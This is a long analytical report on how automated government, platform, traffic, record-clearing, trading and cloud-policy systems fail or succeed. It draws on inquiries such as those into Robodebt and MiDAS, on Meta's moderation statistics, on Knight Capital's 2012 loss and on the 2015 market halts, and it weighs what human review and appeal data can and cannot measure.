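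"Wrong" also has a narrow meaning here. The reviewers checked whether the claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud. In most of the reversals, the claimant had been overpaid by mistake and should have repaid the money without a fraud finding or a penalty of up to 400%.

The reviewers were also more cautious than the original system. They reversed any finding based on averaged quarterly wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not. This was the right way to handle missing evidence because it put the burden of proof back on the agency, but some of the people they cleared may have been guilty.

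The state stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and finished its review two years later. The cases involved 49,910 people. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, the Associated Press reported. A $20 million class action settlement did not receive final approval until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Most of those affected got nothing from it, because the state's Supreme Court had limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Only 8,205 people qualified, and 3,206 of them filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. In Cahoo's separate federal case, an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown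 that the procedures in their cases broke clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

### Three separate problems in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. This is separate from the child benefit that Zouridis and colleagues studied, which another agency runs. Tens of thousands of parents had to repay sums that many could not afford. Some lost their homes, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A harsh law, a harsher way of applying it and a discriminatory risk model all contributed, each causing a different kind of harm.

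The law required the tax office to pay the allowance in advance, based on the parents' own estimate of their income and childcare hours, and then settle the account after the year ended. Parents who had estimated badly could face a large bill, and until 2020 the law had no general hardship clause that let officials reduce it.

The all-or-nothing recovery practice turned small faults into large debts. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €9,600 and the parent must pay €2,400, but the parent can show payments of only €2,000. Under a proportionate rule, the parent would repay €320 of the allowance because of the missing €400. The tax office instead reclaimed the entire €9,600. Its officials, not a computer, had interpreted the law as requiring this, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed for years. In October 2019 the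 court reversed its position and held that the same law allowed proportionate recovery.

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a program that learned from past cases to give benefit applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and later fined the tax office. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of the scores, so they had to look for problems without knowing what had made an application suspicious.

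Some of the worst treatment did not depend on the model. In 2014, a fraud team that suspected a childminding agency stopped the allowance of more than 200 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. In its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials in 2020 criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office.

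The discrimination came partly from the model, but the size of the debts came from the law and the tax office's recovery practice. If the office had abolished the model and kept that practice, it would still have ruined parents, though a different and perhaps less heavily foreign group. If it had kept the model but recovered money proportionately, the parent in the example would have owed €320, although foreign parents would still have faced unfair suspicion.

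The government first counted about 26,000 affected parents but has since recognised more than 40,000. Each is owed at least €30,000, or €1.2 billion in total before compensation for larger losses, and the full cost is several times that. The practice lasted about 14 years. Redress for the parents has taken more than six years so far.

### Whether an official would have prevented it

In each country, officials replaced the question in the law with one that was easier to answer.

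| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mattered | Pay in each fortnight | Whether the claimant meant to deceive | How much the parent had paid |
| What officials used instead | A period's pay, divided evenly | A missed deadline or a ticked box | Whether any payment was missing |
| Who decided | Software, unless the recipient disproved the figure | Software, or staff with the same logic trees | Officials, in some cases after a risk score |

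An official with enough time and the right instructions would have caught most of these errors. A phone call to an employer would have settled the Australian example, and anyone who spoke to Cahoo could have asked why she hadn't replied. But Robodebt's predicted savings depended on avoiding such calls. To add a real review, the government would have had to pursue far fewer cases and give up the predicted savings.

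Michigan's figures come closest to measuring the effect of human review. If investigators had handled the 40,195 computer-only findings at their 44% error rate, about 16,500 fewer findings would have needed reversal, and about 17,700 would still have been wrong. The comparison is rough, because investigators' cases may have been easier or harder, and investigators would probably have made fewer fraud findings in total. Still, 44% is a very high error rate for a process that included a person. The court record helps explain it, because staff could follow the same logic trees as the computer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) adds that, about halfway through the review of cases with staff involvement, averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals. Investigators had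 the authority to examine a case but followed a rule that gave the wrong answer.

Michigan's record was still not reassuring after staff took over all fraud findings. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. The figure covers decisions of every kind, and people tend to appeal the doubtful ones, so it does not mean that staff were wrong 41% of the time.

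The Dutch officials read the files and still demanded full repayment, because their superiors and the highest court told them the law required it. Human review helps only if the reviewer may depart from the rule. Dutch student-grant officials once had that discretion and sometimes used it to give women less money.

If caseworkers in Australia and Michigan had had to send each demand themselves, they would have sent fewer than the automated systems did and would have heard the complaints. Australian staff noticed the errors and warned their managers, but the managers left the warnings out of their reports to the minister.

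Michigan passed a law against fraud findings based only on a computer-detected discrepancy. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain in plain language how they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. It did not call for a person to review every case. An outside expert would have needed only a few minutes to find the flaw in "divide by 26", while a caseworker told to apply it might have done so 10,000 times. On this evidence, the Australian remedy looks stronger, provided that somebody has the power to stop a flawed system.

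### Why disasters give no failure rate

Inquiries are unusually good at establishing who knew what. When the Australian class action settled for $112 million in 2021, the victims' lawyers had not seen many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public. Those documents supported a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law, and a second settlement was almost five times as large.

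Governments order inquiries because something has gone wrong, so the reports cannot show how often automation fails. Suppose that 200 agencies automate a benefit and ten of the systems end in scandal. Inquiries find that all ten had made claimants disprove a debt. The ten reports would be the same whether 20 or 190 of the 200 systems had done this. If 20 had, half of the systems with that design failed, and governments should ban it. If 190 had, about 5% failed, and the design may have had little to do with the failures.

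The selection of cases for inquiry is also biased against machines. When a program makes the same mistake in every case, its victims can organise around it and lawyers can represent them as a class. Bad decisions scattered among a thousand caseworkers produce small grievances with no common cause, and no government appoints a royal commission to investigate them. Errors in claimants' favour, such as the food stamps Colorado's system gave to ineligible students, attract even less attention. On the other hand, some harmful systems have probably never come to light. Robodebt ran for more than two years after the Ombudsman had cleared it, and it might have run longer if people had not taken it to court.

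To estimate a failure rate for automated benefits systems, researchers would have to choose the systems before knowing how they turned out, then count the mistakes in each, including those nobody had complained about. A longer list of scandals, with cases such as South Africa's relief grant or the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, would not provide that estimate.

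## Operating data from platforms, traffic cameras and automatic record clearing

Most automated enforcement never leads to an inquiry, but platforms, road authorities and courts publish routine figures on it, and researchers sometimes compare places or periods with and without a system. This evidence covers the uneventful cases that inquiries leave out, although the organisation running a system often chooses what to count.

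### Twenty-one million decisions a day

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted something, and to send a copy of the explanation to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion of these explanations from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. If a person spent one minute on each, the platforms would need about 44,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day.

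The platforms described 43% of these decisions as fully automated. That figure is a poor measure of how they police speech. Maynard, in *DSA statements of reasons*, found that one platform, Google Shopping, files the large majority of the statements, almost all of them about product listings that fall outside what the marketplace accepts. If one company files 70% of the statements, the overall share could be 43% whether the other platforms automate all of their decisions or none.

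Users appealed decisions to the platforms 165 million times in the law's first two years and won 30% of the time, which reversed about 50 million decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Like the 41% of appealed decisions that judges in Michigan changed, the 30% is not an error rate, because it covers only decisions that were appealed.

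### What appeals can measure

Suppose a platform removes a million posts in a month, receives 10,000 appeals and grants 6,000 of them. Assume it judges every appeal correctly, so the other 4,000 came from people who had broken the rules. The table gives three situations that would produce these figures.

| Posts wrongly removed | Wronged users who appeal | Successful appeals | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
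| 7,500 | 80% | 6,000 | 0.75% |
| 60,000 | 10% | 6,000 | 6% |
| 300,000 | 2% | 6,000 | 30% |

An outsider can tell from the appeals alone that at least 0.6% of the removals were wrong, but cannot set an upper limit. Making appeals harder would also reduce the number of successful appeals without preventing any mistakes.

Appeals are useful for finding where a system goes wrong. If one rule accounts for 5% of removals but 40% of reversals, someone should check how the programmers encoded it. Appeals also show how long wronged people wait for a correction. They show very little about violations the system misses, because people who get away with them have no reason to appeal.

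The number of people who appeal depends on what they have lost and how hard it is to appeal. A driver whose account Uber has deactivated has more reason to appeal than someone whose joke was removed from a social media platform. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). If the Commission is right, more people on those platforms have a grievance than the number of appeals suggests.

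YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, is a real example of the problem in the table. YouTube's first *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) counted about 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of that year. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes, so about 2.2 million claims, or 0.3% of the total, did not survive a challenge. The figures do not show whether the undisputed 99.5% were correct.

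Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. In more than 90% of cases the rights holder leaves the video up and takes its advertising income, which costs the uploader nothing if the video earned no money. A dispute goes first to the company that made the claim, which has up to 30 days to answer. An uploader who keeps disputing the claim risks a formal takedown request and a strike against the channel, and three strikes can get the channel closed. If 5% of the undisputed claims were wrong, there would be another 36 million mistakes, about sixteen times as many as the disputes revealed.

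Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, measures its errors by rechecking a sample of its removals rather than relying on appeals, and it publishes the result.

### Meta turns its automated enforcement down

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company measures precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Reviewers take a sample of the content that Meta has acted on and label each item again as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. A precision of 90% means that one removal in ten was a mistake. The reviewers apply Meta's own rules on Meta's behalf, and because they sample only removals, precision does not account for violating content that the system missed.

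In January 2025 Meta said it had been removing too much content. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. It decided to search proactively only for illegal and high-severity material and rely more on user reports for the rest. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

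Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved since the end of 2024. The company's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%.

Some of that fall may have come from removing less. Meta took down 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, and 5.1 million for bullying, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). If precision stays the same, halving removals also halves mistaken removals, and more enforcement produces more false positives, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes.

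The precision figures are therefore more informative than the count of mistakes. The estimate for December 2024 implied a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the latest figures, about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026. On these figures, wrong removals fell from between 100 and 200 in every 1,000 to about 80 or 90. The improvement may be small, and the older estimate may not cover quite the same actions.

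Meta prefers to cite the share of all posts that it wrongly removes, which is fewer than one in 1,000. This is true, but nearly all posts are harmless, so the figure makes Meta's enforcement look more accurate than it is, just as the 99% accuracy figure did for the made-up fraud software. About one in eleven of the posts Meta removes is removed by mistake, and that rate is more relevant to someone whose post has just disappeared. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reported that Meta counted 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total.

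### Whether harmful content increased

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. In early 2025 it reported that prevalence was largely unchanged, apart from small rises in bullying and in violent content on Facebook. The figures for violent and graphic content have changed considerably since then.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
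|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

On these numbers, violent content's share of views is about three times what it was before the change. Not all of that increase can fairly be blamed on weaker enforcement. If the new labelling explains most of the jump in 2025, the earlier figures were probably too low, and nobody can say what the level would have been under the old policy. But the change in measurement also means that Meta cannot show that the cutback did no harm. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report, notes that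 Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules at about the same time. Posts that the new rules permit do not count towards prevalence, even if they upset many people.

Still, Meta's own measure showed no large rise in violations after hateful-conduct removals fell by half, which suggests that many of the removals had done little good. An independent researcher could determine whether that is true from a random sample of posts labelled under both the old and new rules.

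Automated systems also fail suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. A quarterly average hides an episode like that, and so would an appeal rate if few of the people affected appealed.

### Language models in place of moderators

After scaling back its older automated systems, Meta began replacing human moderators with newer systems. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), the company said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever a model had consistently beaten its existing methods in testing. It reported that one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that another stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. People would still write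 the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals against losing an account. Meta also said it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that by June language models had taken over about half of the review requests people used to handle at Meta, and that the company planned to raise this to 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026) overstated the plan in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, writing that AI would soon make virtually all content decisions on Meta's platforms, when the plan covered only review requests for those types of content.

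Meta says its models make 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the switch to AI moderation should save the company billions of dollars a year, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason. If the tests are representative, the gain in accuracy is real but modest, since the models would wrongly remove 87 posts for every 100 that people wrongly remove.

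Employees give a less favorable account. In November 2026, several told the Guardian that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (extract in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They said the models struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a bad decision fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

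Both accounts could be correct. Meta's figure is an average, and a model can make fewer errors than people overall while doing worse in a language such as Amharic. The employees see the cases that went wrong, and their jobs are at stake. Meta chose the tests and has not published them in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Error rates for each language would help show who is right.

Two features of Meta's new arrangement make its mistakes harder to see. Meta has started using AI to measure the prevalence of violations as well as to enforce its rules. If both models misclassify posts containing the same slang, the violations that enforcement misses will also be missing from the prevalence statistics. Meta has also not said who will decide appeals about individual posts. If a similar model is used, it may repeat the original mistake, and the reversal rate will fall because errors are left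 uncorrected.

### Automating the checks on Meta's own products

Meta has also applied automated review to its own product teams. For years, a team of reviewers had to check whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread false information before the company released it to billions of users. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. A person would review the project only if it raised new risks or the team asked for help.

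Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and was auditing the results. The documents suggested it was also considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and violent content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, said that product teams are judged partly on how quickly they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking that missed significant risks. This objection is stronger than the general worry about AI, because the decision relies on answers from the people who most want a quick approval, and even a perfect program can evaluate only those answers.

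Meta's deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, disputed the report in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that AI "is not making risk decisions" and that the system applied rules people had written in advance, for instance on data deletion. If so, much of the process is a set of encoded rules that an expert could read and test.

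In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. One reason given in the internal memo was the move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), by the executive who wrote that memo, is the most recent official account. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk reviews a year, and Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback". In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check it for accuracy and concentrate on the unusual cases. Protti says the results are faster and more accurate but doesn't give error rates or say how many products an expert examined before launch.

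Meta has moved some privacy checks from the review into its software. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes code that applies privacy controls when a program reads data. These checks do not depend on how well a product team filled in its questionnaire, but they cover only rules that can be stated in terms of data.

No appeal statistics exist for these automated reviews, because people harmed by a bad product never learn that a review took place. Meta has not published its audit results either, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of the reviews.

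### Speed cameras and crashes

Researchers can judge traffic cameras by counting crashes, a measure that does not depend on the operator's own labels. The standard review is *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010), written for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. All 28 of its studies that measured crashes found fewer after cameras were installed. Near the cameras, crashes fell by 8% to 49%, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. The reviewers rated the studies moderate in quality at best, and none was a randomised trial.

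The range is wide partly because cities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. A junction that averages four crashes a year might have eight in an unlucky year. If the city then installs a camera and crashes return to four the next year, the camera appears to have halved them. Statisticians call this return to the average regression to the mean, and a study that ignores it will exaggerate the camera's benefit.

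In *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017), Cheng Keat Tang studied about 2,500 fixed cameras in Britain. Tang estimated that collisions fell by 17% to 39% and deaths by 58% to 68% within 500 metres of a camera. Further away the benefit disappeared, and beyond 1.5 kilometres there were signs that collisions had increased. Drivers seem to have slowed down for the camera and sped up afterwards, obeying the speed limit only where a machine enforced it, although it applied to the whole road.

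Average speed cameras time a car between two points. Owen, Ursachi and Allsop (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain*, estimated that they reduced fatal and serious collisions by about 36%, after allowing for regression to the mean and the general trend.

Red-light cameras have a weaker record. Houston voters chose to remove theirs in a 2010 referendum, which let researchers estimate the cameras' effect without relying on the city's choice of where to install them. In *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, Gallagher and Fisher (2020) found that the cameras led to fewer side-on collisions between crossing cars but more accidents of other kinds, such as when a driver brakes hard at a yellow light and is hit from behind. Although fewer drivers ran red lights, the study found no evidence that the cameras reduced accidents or injuries overall.

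### Who receives the tickets

California's legislators hoped that cameras would avoid the racial bias of police stops. Evidence from Chicago partly supports them. No officer chose which drivers to ticket, but Hopkins and Sanchez (2022), reporting for ProPublica, found that households in the city's mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP codes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white ZIP codes between 2015 and 2019. The busiest speed cameras stood on wide, four-lane roads, which encourage fast driving, and many of those roads run through Black neighbourhoods.

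That comparison is based on where people live. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Wenfei Xu and colleagues (2024) used location data from mobile phones to estimate who was driving on each Chicago road. On a road where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets, roughly in proportion to their share of traffic, but made up about 70% of the people whom the police stopped.

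The cameras removed most of the unfairness that comes from officers choosing whom to stop, but not the unfairness that comes from decisions about roads and camera sites. A city can reduce the latter by narrowing the road, which also slows drivers without fining anyone. A flat fine is also hardest on people with little money, so California's law requires lower penalties for people on low incomes, though they may have to ask for them.

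### Clearing criminal records without a petition

In all of these cases a machine imposes a restriction or a penalty, but automation can also give people something that a manual procedure kept from them in practice. Many American states let a person seal or set aside an old conviction, which hides it from most employers and landlords, although the police and courts can usually still see it. Traditionally the person had to apply, which meant finding out that the option existed, getting a copy of the record, filling in forms, paying fees and often attending a hearing.

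In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), Prescott and Starr followed everyone in Michigan who became eligible for an expungement and found that only 6.5% obtained one within five years. They had no reason to think that the others were more dangerous or did not want a clean record. Most of the others had not heard of the procedure, could not afford it or did not want to deal with a court again.

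Under "clean slate" laws, people do not have to apply to have their criminal records sealed. A program searches the state's records for cases that meet fixed conditions, such as the type of offence and the years since the sentence, and the state seals the matching cases. Pennsylvania passed the first of these laws in 2018, and at least a dozen states have followed. In the law's first year of operation, Pennsylvania sealed more than 30 million cases belonging to over a million people. Many were minor offences or charges that never led to a conviction.

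Michigan allows a more direct comparison because it had the petition system that Prescott and Starr studied. When its automatic system started in April 2023, state officials said that more than a million people would have at least one conviction cleared, and that about 400,000 would be left with no convictions. At the old rate of uptake, about 65,000 of the million would have had a conviction cleared by petition within five years. The comparison is rough because the new law also made more people eligible, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

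The program works well here because the legislature wrote conditions that a computer can check. Nobody has to decide whether the person has reformed, as a judge might have done at a hearing. Some people would call that a loss, because a judge could have refused someone who met every condition but still seemed dangerous, and a prosecutor could have objected. Prescott and Starr found that only about 7% of those who received an expungement were arrested again within five years, which suggests that the risk is low. But a judge had approved those people, and people cleared by a program may reoffend more often.

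Clearing a record may also help less than its supporters hoped. Prescott and Starr found that wages rose by more than 20% in the year after an expungement, compared with the person's previous path, but people may petition because they are about to look for a better job. In *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024) studied laws that clear records for large groups and found no improvement in employment or earnings on average. The exception was that more people took work through gig platforms, which screen applicants by their records. They suggest that a conviction damages a career early on, and that this damage is hard to undo years later.

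When a clean slate program misses someone, the mistake leaves them no worse off than before, unlike Robodebt's errors, which gave debts to people who had done nothing wrong. The person keeps the old record and can usually still file a petition. A program can miss people because an old file lacks the outcome of the case or because two databases spell a name differently. Legislators also write conditions that exclude more people than they expected. Pennsylvania at first refused to seal a conviction if the person still owed court fines, which excluded many poor people, and it dropped that condition in 2020.

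People who are eligible but still have a record may never find out, because states generally do not notify the people they clear or the people they miss. A state therefore cannot use complaints to count the people its program overlooked. It could estimate the number by having a lawyer review a few hundred randomly chosen records that it did not clear.

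## Failure reports from financial markets and cloud computing

In stock trading and cloud computing, the rules often apply to software, which can send thousands of orders or requests in the time a person needs to read one, so nobody can approve each one in advance. When the automatic checks fail, regulators and companies often publish a timeline accurate to the minute, because the machines log what they do. Like official inquiries, these reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often safeguards break.

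### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

A stockbroker in the United States can let a customer's trading program send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code. Some brokers used to let these orders through without checking them. Traders called this "naked" access, and by one 2009 estimate it accounted for 38% of trading volume. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, prohibited it in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

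The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* illustrates why the checks must happen before orders reach the market. If a program that can place 1,000 orders a second malfunctions and keeps ordering 300 shares at $20 each, and nobody notices for two minutes, it will send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule therefore requires a broker's systems to block any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurances. People at the broker must still review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

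The rule is still in force. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing some other trading rules, but it proposed only conforming amendments to this one, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure to 2003.

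Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router had an old feature called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would never stop sending orders if someone switched it on.

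In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time. Starting on 27 July, it installed the new version on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

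At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth kept sending orders. Senior staff saw large positions building up but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

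The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

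Most of Knight's automatic checks examined orders before they reached the router, and nothing adequately compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no program enforced. Staff were supposed to watch a screen that did not display the limit and that lagged when trading was heavy. At the average rate that morning, Knight's unwanted positions grew by $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to react. A program could have compared the account's position with its limit before each order.

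Knight's compliance department had also reviewed the controls as a whole. It listed the existing controls, confirmed that each one worked, and concluded that they satisfied the new rule, but it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

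People could not have reviewed the orders fast enough, but they had time to review the installation. A second technician had several days to check eight servers, and anyone on the mailing list had almost an hour and a half to read one email. The SEC concluded that either check could have prevented the loss.

### A thousand trading halts in one morning

The market access rule covers each broker's own orders. Exchanges also limit how far the price of a share can move, whoever is trading it. Regulators developed the current system, called limit up-limit down, after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market fell by more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered.

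*Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), an analysis for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), explains how this safeguard works. A computer averages the share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around the average, usually 5% either way for large companies. The band is twice as wide in the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the day. Trades outside the band are not allowed. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange halts trading for at least five minutes. The halt gives people time to judge what the share is worth, and few other automatic safeguards slow a system down to human speed.

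On Monday 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in overseas markets, there were 1,278 trading halts, compared with 39 on a typical day. Most were in exchange-traded products, funds that trade like a share and often hold a basket of other shares. The SEC counted 1,058 halts in 327 of these products, while 80% of all such products had none, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. One fund stopped trading 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017).

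Wilson and colleagues found that the halts followed the rules as written. The problems came from how the rules interacted with each other and with trading firms' safeguards. More than 60% of the halts stopped rising prices, mostly because the bands narrowed at 9:45. Before then, a fund that started at $100 could drop to $90 without leaving its band. If it then traded at $90 for five minutes, the narrower band let it rise only to $94.50 before a halt became possible, even if $100 was the right price. The NYSE's electronic exchange, Arca, had its own price limits for restarting after a halt. SEC staff concluded that these limits slowed the recovery and may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

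Meanwhile, buyers who might have steadied the falling prices were dropping out. Market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, often value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds, and trading in some of those shares had halted or not yet begun. Some market makers' programs probably treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut down. Other firms reached the risk limits that the market access rule requires, which are meant to prevent another failure like Knight's, and could not place more orders until someone overrode the limits by hand.

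A separate safeguard, which halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, did not activate. The official index fell only 5.2%, although a large fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The SEC staff study, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces in part, attributes the gap to the index's use of Friday's closing prices for NYSE shares that had not opened yet. By 9:35, only 38% of the NYSE companies in the index had opened for trading. Although the safeguard followed its encoded rule, it missed the kind of fall it was meant to catch. The lack of a halt may have been lucky, because the fund had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40, when a market-wide halt might still have been in force.

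The counts and times come from trading records and are reliable. The explanation of why market makers withdrew rests largely on interviews with firms that had reason to blame the rules. It comes from a report by an exchange company whose own limits the SEC staff had criticised. The halts can't explain all of the turmoil, because a fund that holds Nasdaq shares fell much further than the shares did, even though all of those shares had opened on time.

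Regulators and exchanges then adjusted the rules. Many halts had resulted from a bad starting price for funds that did not trade at the open, so from July 2016 the system used the previous day's close instead. This reduced halts in those securities, but the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that "straddle states" became more common. In a straddle state, the best offer to buy or sell lies outside the band, so nobody can accept it, but no halt begins and the state can last for hours. In January 2017 the SEC also approved a rule that other exchanges must generally wait for a share's main exchange to set a price before they resume trading, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). Previously, they could resume after ten minutes.

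### A rule kept as a file

Cloud computing companies rent out servers, storage and databases, and customers' programs create or delete these by sending requests. Many organisations check the requests with policy as code, which means keeping their rules as versioned, testable files. A rule against databases without passwords might look like this:

```
deny if
    action is "create database"
    and password is empty
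```

Suppose a program requests a new database without setting a password. The enforcement point, the part of the system that intercepts the request, holds it and sends the details to the policy engine. The engine checks them against the rule requiring a password and returns "deny", and the enforcement point refuses the request. Engineers now put similar checks around AI agents.

Because the rule is a file, a colleague can read it, see who changed it and restore an earlier version. Engineers can also write tests for it before anyone relies on it.

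| Test request | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| Create a database with a password | Allow |
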